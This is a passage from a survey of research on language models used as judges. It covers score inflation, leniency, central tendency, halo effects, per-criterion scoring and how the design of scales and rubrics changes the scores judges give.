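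These percentages come from one small 2025 model, GPT-5-mini, rating people's performance, so they may not apply to judges that grade answers. The contrast between the three tests is more useful than the percentages. When GPT-5-mini rated one person at a time with the 20% definitions, it inflated its ratings of executives and applications, but not of workers, for whom the prompt included a measurement and the overall average.

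### Judge and human averages on the same answers

In direct comparisons, language-model judges often, but not always, score work higher than human raters do. In a study by Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people worked with a GPT or Claude model to produce an image, a message to an employer and humorous acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5 on four criteria per task, and three human raters scored 54 submissions from each task with the same rubric. For work made with GPT models, GPT-5's scores averaged 3.85 and the human raters' scores averaged 3.52. For work made with Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40.

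GPT-5 thus gave higher scores than the raters in both cases, and the gap was about twice as large for work made with its own family of models. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The overall bias also depends on who the raters were. The three raters' scores had an average correlation of only 0.30, and three other people might have given higher or lower scores.

Two small, older judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were further off. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a positive bias for both. The bias and mean absolute error imply that scores above the human ones accounted for 92% of LLaMA-3-8B's total error and 76% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Subtracting the bias would not make either a good judge, because their correlations with the human scores were only 0.28 and 0.34.

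Newer judges showed a smaller bias in an Arabic evaluation. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with native-speaking experts on 302 answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. The scores are percentages, calculated from criteria that add points for required content and subtract points for errors. On average, four judges scored the answers higher than the experts did: Grok 4.3 by 2.0 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.3, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.1 and Qwen Plus by 6.6. GPT-5.4 scored them 1.1 points lower. On individual answers, the judges' scores typically differed from the experts' by 10 to 13 points in either direction.

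The design of the rubric made leniency more likely. An expert wrote each penalty after finding that error in that answer, and the judge then decided whether the error was there. If the judge disagreed with the expert about a penalty, the score could only go up. The judge could be stricter than the expert only by withholding points for required content. Each answer also had just one human grader, and the Egyptian experts graded more leniently than the Iraqi ones.

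Shih, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, reach the opposite conclusion about their judge, Gemini-3-pro, which scored three models' answers on text, audio, video and image tasks from 0 to 5. They say its scores were 0.1 to 0.3 points below the average of three human annotators, but their table of average scores doesn't support this. Across the 12 combinations of model and task type, the judge's scores averaged only 0.01 points below the human scores. They were 0.27 points higher for Gemini-2.5, 0.10 lower for Phi-4 and 0.20 lower for Qwen-2.5.

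The annotators also rated Gemini-2.5 highest on all four types of task, so the judge exaggerated the difference between the strongest model and the other two. It may have favoured a model from its own family, or it may have used more of the scale than people did. The results fit both explanations because Gemini-2.5 was both the related model and the best.

Ye and colleagues found almost no bias when DeepSeek V4 Flash, which also scored fluency, judged whether each answer reasoned correctly from a fact that the researchers had altered inside the answering model. The judge's scores averaged 3.21 and the human raters' 3.17, with a correlation of 0.88. In the prompt, the researchers described every score from 0 to 5, asked for a short rationale before the score, and told the judge to choose the lower score when unsure. Any of these features might have prevented inflation, but the researchers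 did not test the judge without them.

Some judges score lower than people do. On the Brazilian practice essays, Sunkavalli found that 11 of 12 judges differed from the human reference by more than chance would explain. Their biases ranged from +30 to −189 points out of 1,000, or about +0.1 to almost −0.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. The human scores came from essay-correction websites, and the dataset does not identify the graders. If those graders were generous, some of the judges may have been closer to the official standard than the graders were.

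### Lenient and severe judges

Judges differ so much that no single figure for inflation fits them all. Examiners call the constant part of this difference severity. On four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that the harshest and most generous of 11 judges differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the gap between the extremes of 11 judges tends to be larger than the gap between two raters.

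Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, estimated severity while allowing for the difficulty of the question and the ability of the model that answered it. Their benchmark has 820 problems, and five judges scored the answers of 53 combinations of model and setting. Each score lies between 0 and 1. The researchers converted it to a logit, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and fitted the equation

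y = a(θ − b) + γ + ε

Here y is the converted score, θ is the ability of the answering model, b is the difficulty of the problem, and a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. γ is the judge's leniency, and ε is the remaining error. The last column of the table converts each judge's γ into the score that judge would give an answer that a judge of average leniency would score 0.50.

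| Judge | Leniency (γ) | Score for the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.560 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.485 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.208 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.296 | 0.43 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | −0.541 | 0.37 |

Gemini 3 Flash is the most lenient of the five, but Gemini 3.5 Flash is stricter than average, so a model's family is a poor guide to its severity. The judges' raw scores differ by at most 8.2 percentage points, much less than the last column might suggest. A shift in logits changes a score most when it is near 0.50 and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 1. The judges also agreed almost perfectly on which models were better, with an average correlation of 0.996 between their estimates of ability.

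The five values of γ add up to zero by construction, so they show which judges are more generous than the others, but not whether any of them is more generous than people. The scoring rule multiplies the credit for each criterion by the judge's stated confidence. A judge that awards full credit with a confidence of 0.9 therefore contributes only 0.9, and some of what Patel and colleagues measure as severity may come from stated confidence below 1.

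Severity also changes when a provider updates a model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found a shift in every pair. The largest was 133 points out of 1,000, or about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If a school changed to the newer model between two exams, its average could fall by that much even if the pupils wrote just as well. Sunkavalli also found that rewording the rubric considerably changed the judges' order from harshest to most generous in English (a rank correlation of 0.56) but changed it little in Portuguese (0.89).

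### Scores pulled towards the middle

Sunkavalli's judges also scored weak essays too high and strong ones too low. This pattern is called central tendency, and averaging the scores can hide it. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* using the clock drawing test, in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. Scores run from 0 for an unrecognisable drawing to 5 for an accurate one, and the sample had about 100 drawings at each level.

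GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans scored 0. It gave a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings that humans scored 5, and a 5 to only 22. Because 92% of its scores were within one point of the human score, a developer who looked only at that figure would miss these errors. Errors on the lowest-scoring drawings matter most for a clinic, since those drawings come from the patients with the clearest signs of impairment.

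Errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards, so any imperfect judge will show some pull towards the middle. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on human scores of clock drawings. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of the drawings and the trained model on 25.6%, a smaller difference than the counts for 0 and 5 suggest.

GPT-5 gave a 5 to about 26% of the drawings that people had scored 4 and 22% of those they had scored 5, as one would expect if it couldn't tell the two groups apart. This explanation fits the scores at least as well as the one from Zhang and colleagues, who argue that GPT-5 can tell a 4 from a 5 but holds back from the top score. Their evidence is that it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that people had scored 4. Some other judges also scored severely. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3 or less to 72% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or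 5.

A narrow spread and a shifted average appeared separately when models had to predict how people would rate videos. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) reports that Qwen's predictions clustered near the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.82 compared with 1.43 for the human ratings. Gemini's predictions were too low, averaging 2.66 compared with 3.51 for the human ratings, but they correlated better with those ratings (0.38) than Qwen's did (0.24).

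A narrower spread than the human one is not always a fault. When the evidence is weak, the safest guess is close to the average. If a judge's scores have the right average and a correlation of r with the human scores, their squared error is smallest when

judge's standard deviation = r × human standard deviation

For Qwen, this would be 0.24 × 1.43, or 0.34. Its predictions were therefore too spread out to minimize error. GPT-5-mini's estimates for the image-typing workers show the same principle. For a worker who got 30% correct on the one visible page, it estimated about 36% overall, which is closer to the average of 42.5% and nearly the best possible estimate.

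Caution of this kind can explain why scores crowd in the middle, but not why they are inflated, because it draws scores towards the true average. GPT-5-mini's average of 3.57 for the executives was well above the 3 that the definitions required. Even when cautious scores minimise the error, a developer who looks for 1s to find the worst answers will miss most of them.

### What causes inflation and compression

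The best-tested explanation is that a judge may avoid the ends of the scale because it has not seen scored examples of a 0 or a 5. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 30 clock drawings with their scores, five for each level, its mean absolute error fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The share of 5s it recognised rose from 22% to 52%, but the share of 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. Scored examples also reduced the crowding in the video study without removing it. The lack of examples therefore explains part of the compression, and in the clock test it explains more at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

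Anchors may also work only when the judge has a measurement to apply them to. Rilke and Sliwka's 20% definitions removed the inflation for workers whose output was measured, but not for executives or for applications rated one at a time. These tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having a measurement.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether medical language makes models score more cautiously. They removed every clinical term from the prompt and presented the task as a check of image quality. The error rose from 0.67 to 0.82, and GPT-5 correctly scored only 5% of the 5s. Caution about making a diagnosis is therefore unlikely to explain the errors.

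Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models imitate people. Appraisals and articles about business leaders tend to be polite, and a model trained on them may learn to avoid harsh verdicts. Rilke and Sliwka did not test this, which would require varying the training text. Their results suggest that any imitation is selective, because GPT-5-mini did not copy the supervisors' generosity when a bonus was at stake. Imitation also does not explain why some of Sunkavalli's judges were harsher than the human graders.

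Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards outputs that people prefer, could also make the model score too generously. Zhang and colleagues propose a related effect, in which the model picks up human raters' reluctance to use extreme scores. These studies used finished models and tested neither idea. A proper test would compare the same model before and after this stage of training. Nearly all commercial models go through some version of it, and they still range from lenient to severe, so its effect can't be the same for every judge.

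A judge may also give a bad answer a high score because it fails to detect the answer's errors. This would inflate scores for bad answers more than for good ones, as happened with the job applications. Abdoli and colleagues attribute leniency in their study to errors that the judges failed to mark. The rubric described each of those errors, so the difficulty was in recognising them rather than finding them unaided. All five judges were less accurate on cultural questions than on linguistic ones, where a word form or grammatical rule is easier to check.

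Zheng and colleagues tested this cause more directly in a maths experiment. GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers once it had a separately worked solution. The judge and the answers stayed the same, so the extra knowledge probably made the difference. But the experiment was small, and they counted wrong verdicts instead of measuring how far scores rose.

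## Why relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness and creativity are scored differently

Criteria differ in how much information a judge needs beyond the text it is scoring. A worked solution, for example, helps a judge find a mistake in a maths answer but adds little if the judge only has to decide whether the answer is on topic. Criteria also differ in how easily a judge can confuse a visible feature, such as length or polish, with the quality it is meant to score. A judge that scores relevance much as people do may therefore still be unreliable on accuracy or creativity.

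### Relevance

A judge can score relevance mostly from the question and the answer. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how well models answer questions about computer-science papers. One question asked how a method for training safer chatbots had performed against two named alternatives. Claude 4 replied that the paper's comparison was very limited. The reply is on topic and deserves a high score for relevance, but it is wrong, because the paper gives win rates for the methods. A judge needs the paper or a reference answer to detect that error.

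A judge can mistake shared vocabulary for relevance. If someone asks why a treaty failed, an answer that describes what the treaty contained will repeat many words from the question without addressing it. A relevant answer can also share few words with the question. If the question uses a drug's generic name and the answer uses only its brand name, the judge has to know that both names refer to the same drug.

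On SummEval, the largest judge in Narayanan's study did as well as a single expert on relevance but worse on coherence. SummEval defines relevance as selecting the important content from an article, which overlaps with comprehensiveness, so the result is only a rough guide to how well judges recognise an off-topic answer.

### Accuracy

To score accuracy, a judge also needs to know the relevant facts, and judges disagree more about it than about qualities they can see in the response itself. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had nine models carry out each of 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific AI service. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5) scored the 1,602 results from 0 to 10 on eight criteria. The judges could open the files the models had produced but had no reference answers.

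The judges ranked the nine models almost identically. Kendall's W was 0.955, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. But their average overall scores were 5.37, 6.24 and 6.38, a spread of about one point. That difference affects which models reach an 8, which the rubric defined as work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. Two judges gave two of the models an average of at least 8, while the strictest judge gave no model an average that high.

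Two judges' scores for the same result differed by an average of 1.47 points on scientific accuracy but only 0.59 on communication, which covers structure, length and tone. The judges were within one point of each other 60% of the time on accuracy and 91% on communication. The models' average scores varied widely on both, from 3.62 to 8.12 on accuracy and from 3.85 to 8.80 on communication, so the judges didn't agree more on communication simply because all the models wrote equally well. On accuracy, the judges still put the results in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.76, so much of their disagreement was about how high the scores should be.

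No person scored these results, so the figures measure only how well the judges agree with one another, and judges can agree on the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared four judges with human ratings on seven datasets with graded scores. Three were language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), and the fourth was Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. On all seven datasets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Either noise in the human ratings or errors shared by the judges could produce this pattern.

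Much of the gap between these judges and people arose because the judges gave lower scores. Rao and Callison-Burch corrected for this by moving each judge's scores on a criterion up or down by whole points until they matched the human ratings as often as possible, and they did the same for individual human raters. On 27 of 31 criteria, the judges then matched the ratings about as often as a single person did, or more often. One of the four exceptions was factuality in answers to everyday questions, where the judges were 12.7 percentage points behind.

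On that same dataset, knowing only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written an answer was enough to match 68.1% of the human scores, compared with 65.0% to 71.6% for the three language-model judges. A judge could therefore appear competent just by recognising ChatGPT's style, without checking the facts, although the study doesn't show that any of them did.

Giving a judge the facts in the prompt is not always enough either. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), 20 language models explained why a rule system had denied a request, such as an application for public housing. Three judges received the rules, the case and the explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the reasons given were true. Because the rules were exact, a program could work out which rules had caused each denial.

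Arunkumar evaluated the ratings using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half. If two true explanations score 5 and 4, and two false ones score 4 and 2, the true explanation scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 3.5 / 4, or 0.875. Perfect separation gives 1, and chance gives 0.5. Like correlation, AUROC does not measure whether the scores are too high overall.

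The correctness ratings barely distinguished explanations that named a rule behind the denial from those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or a 5, so the scores could do little to separate them. The test may slightly understate the judges' accuracy, because an explanation can contain only true facts about a case without naming a rule that caused the denial. Even so, ratings this close to chance are almost useless for finding false explanations.

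Judges may also miss errors in fluent writing. Arunkumar cites Wu and Aji (2025), in which judges favoured fluent answers that contained factual mistakes.

### Comprehensiveness

Comprehensiveness depends on what an answer leaves out, so a judge needs some idea of what a full answer would contain. In one of Arunkumar's cases, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone was enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B's explanation mentioned only the assets. The explanation is true and would fairly earn a 5 for accuracy, but a family that acted on it would bring its assets under the limit, apply again and be denied again.

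A second question in the same prompt exposed such omissions by asking whether the request would succeed if the person changed the facts that the explanation named and nothing else. To answer, a judge has to check the explanation against every rule. GPT-6 Luna's ratings separated explanations that could lead to approval from those that could not with an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC was 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B, so the question did not help every judge equally.

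On the same task, the three judges' correctness ratings had AUROCs of 0.62, 0.57 and 0.56. These results are weak evidence against the ratings, which were meant to measure correctness rather than completeness. But a developer who asked the judges only about correctness would have learned very little about whether the explanations were complete.

Because most open questions have no list of rules to check against, Chen and colleagues used reference answers based on authors' replies to their papers' reviewers. Their judges scored correctness and completeness separately, from 0 to 5. Correctness resembles precision, the share of an answer's content that is right, and completeness resembles recall, the share of the necessary content that the answer includes. If the reference makes five points and an answer gives three of them plus one false statement, its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5.

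An answer can gain recall by adding material but can't lose it, so a completeness score on its own rewards length. One system in the test repeated a sentence more than 100 times and produced 19,867 characters. Chen and colleagues therefore combined correctness and completeness into one score and multiplied it by a score for conciseness:

combined score = 2 × correctness × completeness / (correctness + completeness)

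final score = combined score × conciseness / maximum conciseness

GPT-5 scored 69.1 out of 100 for correctness and 67.3 for completeness, giving a combined score of 68.2. Its conciseness score of 54.9 lowered the combined score to 37.5.

People also take length as a sign of quality. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied the written reasons people gave for forecasts of political and economic events. Human ratings of these explanations correlated at 0.62 with their length, measured as the square root of the word count. But length had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the forecasts (less than 0.01 in either direction). A judge that rewarded length would agree fairly well with such ratings, so it could pass a check against human scores for the wrong reason. Zheng and colleagues described a bias towards long answers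 in language-model judges from 2023.

Longer answers are often more complete, however, so penalizing length alone would also be a mistake. When Arunkumar removed a limit of two to four sentences from the prompts of three small models, the share of explanations that could lead to approval rose by 10 to 25 percentage points. A more direct test is to pad an answer with restatements and see whether its comprehensiveness score rises. The human check in *RPC-Bench* could not detect this fault because Chen and colleagues deliberately had people compare answers of similar length.

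Rao and Callison-Burch's judges fell furthest behind people in rating how informative a chatbot was over a whole conversation, once the difference in level between the judges' and people's scores was removed. On this criterion, the judges were 16.2 percentage points less likely than a single human rater to match the average rating. Informativeness isn't quite the same as comprehensiveness, but it also depends on what the chatbot could have said.

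### Creativity

Creativity has no agreed standard. Whether an idea is original depends on what the reader has seen before, so a plot twist that surprises one reader may be a cliché to a fiction editor. Unusual words and elaborate imagery are easy to notice, and a judge can mistake them for originality. Human ratings are an unreliable standard because people who rate creative work may agree only weakly, as Morabito and colleagues' raters did.

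Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tried to supply a standard by giving the judge a published story for comparison. They used 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, along with stories that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude had each written from the same plots. Human experts had assessed the stories with 14 yes-or-no tests of creative writing, covering fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration.

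When ten language models, all from 2024 or earlier, applied the tests without a reference story, their rank correlations with the experts ranged from −0.40 to 0.25. In the new method, the judge compared each generated story with the published one on every test, using five levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". It then repeated the comparison with the stories in the opposite order. A story passed a test if it was, on average, no more than slightly worse than the published story, and its creativity score was the number of tests it passed. Claude 3.5's correlation with the experts rose from 0.14 to 0.49, and GPT-4o's from 0.16 to 0.38.

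The improvement was measured on only 36 pairs of stories, formed from three generated stories for each of 12 plots. Claude 3.5's agreement with the experts' ordering rose from 64% of pairs without a reference to 75% with one, a difference of four pairs. Li and colleagues also chose the pass mark that best matched the experts' rankings, so the method may do less well on new stories. They acknowledge that it can favour the style of the reference and penalise unconventional writing.

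Newer judges have had trouble with a related quality, how engaging a chatbot's reply is. Rao and Callison-Burch had three language models score it on a three-point scale for two sets of conversations. On PersonaChat, where speakers play assigned characters, the models matched the human score 23% to 27% of the time, compared with 61% for a single human rater. On Topical-Chat, where speakers discuss assigned topics, they matched it 60% to 63% of the time, slightly more often than a human rater did.

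Adding one point to every score would have raised the judges' accuracy on PersonaChat to between 72% and 80%, but lowered it on Topical-Chat to between 35% and 41%. Human raters apparently applied different standards to the same word in the two datasets. Without examples of scored replies, a judge has no basis for choosing between those standards.

### The halo effect

Psychologists call it the halo effect when a rater's impression of one quality, or of the whole answer, pulls the other scores towards it. An elegantly written answer might receive a 5 for accuracy partly because it reads well. The effect is hard to demonstrate because good qualities often occur together. Across the 19 systems in Chen and colleagues' main results, average correctness ranged from 12 to 69 out of 100, but each system's completeness was within about 7 points of its correctness. The judges may have let one score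 affect the other, or strong models may give answers that are both more correct and more complete.

Sunkavalli tried to separate these explanations with a statistical model that predicts each essay score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If a judge who scores an essay higher than predicted for grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted for argument, the two residuals will be correlated. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average of these correlations over all pairs of criteria. For the 12 judges of Brazilian essays, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, with a mean of 0.26.

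Human raters also show a halo effect, and it is unclear whether language-model judges show a stronger one. Two trained raters scored each of two sets of English essays by criterion. On the first set, the judges' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the raters. On the second, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. But when Sunkavalli fitted the statistical model to the human scores alone, the same raters' values fell to between 0 and 0.26. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the result depends so much on the calculation.

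Human ratings may also have some halo effect. In HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, Rao and Callison-Burch found a correlation of 0.94 between people's scores for correctness and for overall helpfulness. A judge that distinguished the two qualities might agree less with those ratings than one that confused them.

In *K-Bench*, the judges gave all nine models lower average scores for scientific accuracy than for communication, with overall averages of 6.22 and 7.33. A good impression of the writing therefore did not completely determine the accuracy score there.

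### One call for all criteria, or one call each

Scoring the criteria in separate calls stops earlier scores from influencing later ones and removes any effect of their order. But the judge still reads the same answer each time, so a polished style can affect every score. The table compares the two methods in four studies.

| Study | What it measured | One call for all | One call each |
|---|---|---|---|
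| Sunkavalli | Median halo, six cheaper judges (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Chen and colleagues | Average agreement with human preferences | 0.835 | 0.841 |
| Arunkumar | AUROC of the outcome question | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Arunkumar | AUROC of the overall quality rating | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Clear wins in accuracy, out of 27 comparisons | 2 | 2 |

Halo fell for five of Sunkavalli's six judges, but less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with people directly, using one judge, GLM-4-Plus, and found a difference of only 0.005.

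Rao and Callison-Burch ran the largest test of scoring all criteria in one call against scoring each separately, using three language models on nine datasets. The two methods were equally accurate to within 5 percentage points in 16 of the 27 comparisons, and the results were inconclusive in seven. Scoring everything in one call was about 6 points more accurate for two judges on essays by English learners. It was 5.3 points less accurate for one judge on answers to everyday questions and 4.5 points less accurate for another on chatbot replies. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the two gains on essays remained significant in the main test. Both judges had scored the essays too low, and they were less harsh when they scored all the criteria together, which may explain the gains.

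Overall accuracy can stay similar even when many individual scores change. When Rao and Callison-Burch switched between a joint prompt for all criteria and a separate call for each, the three judges gave a different score in 12% to 24% of cases. Some of this was ordinary variation, since repeating the same joint prompt on a sample changed 7% to 14% of the scores. Separate calls needed almost five times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, partly because a judge has to write about every criterion under either method.

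The changes were larger in Karvetski and colleagues' study, which scored each forecaster's explanation from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as the use of statistics or extreme confidence. When they asked about one pattern per call instead of all 60, only 59.6% of GPT-4o's scores and 75.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed the same. Other changes to the prompt left at least 82% of scores unchanged. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that a model can distinguish related patterns better when the prompt includes them together. For example, the definition of an explanation based on facts is clearer next to the definition of one that relies on vague generalities. The size of the change does not show which set of scores was better.

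Arunkumar's results suggest that asking a judge one question can usefully influence its answer to another. GPT-6 Luna rated the overall quality of an explanation immediately after rating whether acting on it would work. When Arunkumar asked about quality in a separate call, on 700 of the same explanations, the rating became worse at identifying explanations that could lead to approval. The earlier question had apparently directed the judge towards the outcome. This helps when a developer wants one overall score that takes the outcome into account, but it is a problem when the developer wants to know whether an answer is weak in accuracy or only in style, because each score should then reflect its own criterion.

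## How the scale and the rubric change the score

Besides criteria, the judge needs a scale and a description of what each score means. Changing either can change an answer's score, even with the same judge. Some of these effects are welcome, since a clearer description of a 3 gives the judge more guidance. But the score often also depends on whether the list of descriptions starts with 1 or with 5, which should make no difference.

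### The range of the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales: 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They took 25 items from each of six datasets, which included SummEval, MT-Bench and tests of sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices and truthfulness. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-weight models, all run without a reasoning mode.

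For each item, the researchers compared the models' average score with the students' average. They measured agreement with the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation, which is lower when scores are inflated.

| Scale | Agreement between judges and people | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the scale from 0 to 5, but its lead of 0.013 over the scale from 0 to 100 is small. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.853 from 150 items has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to 0.89. The comparison between scales is more precise than that because they were tested on the same items. Gemini's own agreement with people on the scale from 0 to 100 fell from 0.784 at a temperature of 1 to 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7, a larger difference than any in the table.

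The low figure for the scale from 0 to 10 may be due more to the students than to the judges. The judges agreed with one another slightly better on that scale than on the other two. But the six male students agreed with one another less (0.836, compared with 0.904 on the scale from 0 to 5), and their agreement with the judges fell from 0.839 to 0.751. For the six female students, agreement with the judges fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. A different group of 12 students might not have shown the same drop.

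The best scale also varied by dataset. On MT-Bench, agreement was highest with the 0 to 10 scale (0.570, compared with 0.517 for 0 to 5), while on sentence similarity it was highest with the 0 to 100 scale. Each dataset had only 25 items, so these differences are weak evidence for choosing a scale for a particular task.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also allowed fractions on every scale. A rater could express the same judgment as 3.7 out of 5, 7.4 out of 10 or 74 out of 100. All three scales therefore allowed the same distinctions, and the study compared only their ranges. It did not test the usual arrangement, in which a judge chooses from only five whole numbers.

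### Whole numbers and rounding

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study of toxicity and sentiment ratings comes closer to that arrangement, because three of its four scales used whole numbers. The researchers combined ten reasoning models with the four scales and three prompts of different lengths, making 120 judge designs for each task. They converted every score to the 1-to-7 scale that the human raters had used. On average, a design's bias was 0.11 points in one direction or the other.

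| Scale given to the judge | Size of bias, sentiment | Size of bias, toxicity | Mean absolute error, sentiment | Mean absolute error, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7, whole numbers | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3, whole numbers | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, decimals | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100, whole numbers | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The two finer scales had smaller errors, and rounding can explain most of the difference. Each sentence's human score was an average over 10 or 15 people, such as 3.4, which a judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 cannot give. If errors on the fine scales are roughly normal and rounding adds an independent error of up to half a point, a mean absolute error of 0.33 grows to about 0.40, and one of 0.55 to about 0.60. The actual errors on the scale from 1 to 7 were 0.41 and 0.61. The finer scales probably recorded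 much the same judgements more precisely.

Rounding to a whole number loses more information on a scale from 1 to 5 than on a seven-point scale, because one point is a quarter of the range instead of a sixth. Fractional scores avoid this loss, whether the judge writes them or a program calculates them from the probabilities the judge gives to each possible score token.

This also explains how one study could favour the 0-to-5 scale while the other favoured finer scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues removed the effect of rounding by allowing fractions, so a longer scale had no advantage in precision. Their human raters also used all three scales, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed the scale only for the judges. One study used older models without reasoning on six varied datasets, and the other used mostly 2026 reasoning models on short sentences. Neither study measured how well whole-number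 scores from 1 to 5 match human ratings of relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness and creativity.

The scale from −3 to 3 caused a larger problem. Adding 4 converts it to the scale from 1 to 7, but the judges' toxicity scores on it were 0.31 points too high on average. The likely reason is that 0 looks like the natural score for a harmless sentence, which should get a −3. A 0 converts to a 4, which the human raters' instructions described as "moderately toxic". Sentiment does have a neutral midpoint, and the scale from −3 to 3 caused no extra bias in sentiment scores.

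For one combination of model and prompt, changing only the scale moved the average toxicity score by 0.93 points. Longer prompts, which explained the scores more fully, reduced the problem. Like toxicity, accuracy and relevance range from none to complete, so a centred scale would probably suit them badly too.

The ranking of the judges also depended on the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three best models for sentiment on the seven-point scales, but came eighth to tenth out of ten on the 0-to-100 scale. A developer who changes the scale therefore needs to compare the judges again. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend using several models, because averaging the scores of three models reduced the typical deviation from the human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

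### Round numbers on long scales

A 100-point scale loses precision if the judge uses only a few of the points. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score news summaries from SummEval between 1 and 100. Most of the 64,000 scores fell between 70 and 100, and the models almost never used the range from 1 to 60. They gave 90 and 95 far more often than neighbouring scores such as 92. School and university marks show similar patterns, which the models may have learned from text written by people.

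Stureborg and colleagues also compared how closely GPT-4's scores on each scale matched the experts' ordering of the summaries. They used Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs of summaries that two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Averaged over four criteria, tau was 0.339 on the 1–5 scale, 0.428 on the 1–10 scale and 0.383 on the 1–100 scale.

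The 1 to 5 scale was therefore the worst of these three, whereas the similar 0 to 5 scale was the best in the study by Li, Zhao and colleagues. The number of possible scores probably matters more here than the range, because many summaries tie when there are only five whole numbers to choose from. When GPT-4 could score in thirds of a point from 1 to 5, tau rose from 0.339 to 0.413, close to the result for the 1 to 10 scale.

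Newer models still use few of the values on a long scale. GPT-5, for example, used about 20 distinct values in Landesberg's study. But that is many more than the five available on a scale from 1 to 5, which may be why the 2026 judges in the toxicity and sentiment study had smaller errors on the scale from 0 to 100 than on the one from 1 to 7.

### How much the prompt explains

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also varied how fully the prompt described the task. The shortest prompt gave a brief instruction and the scale. A longer one added guidance and three scored examples. The longest described every score, set out principles and a step-by-step procedure, and included more examples.

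For toxicity, the mean absolute error fell from 0.68 with the shortest prompt to 0.64 with the middle one and 0.50 with the longest. For sentiment, it fell only from 0.39 to 0.36. People agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment, so the judges may have needed more explanation of the raters' standard. The longest prompt added several things at once, so the anchors alone may not explain the gain.

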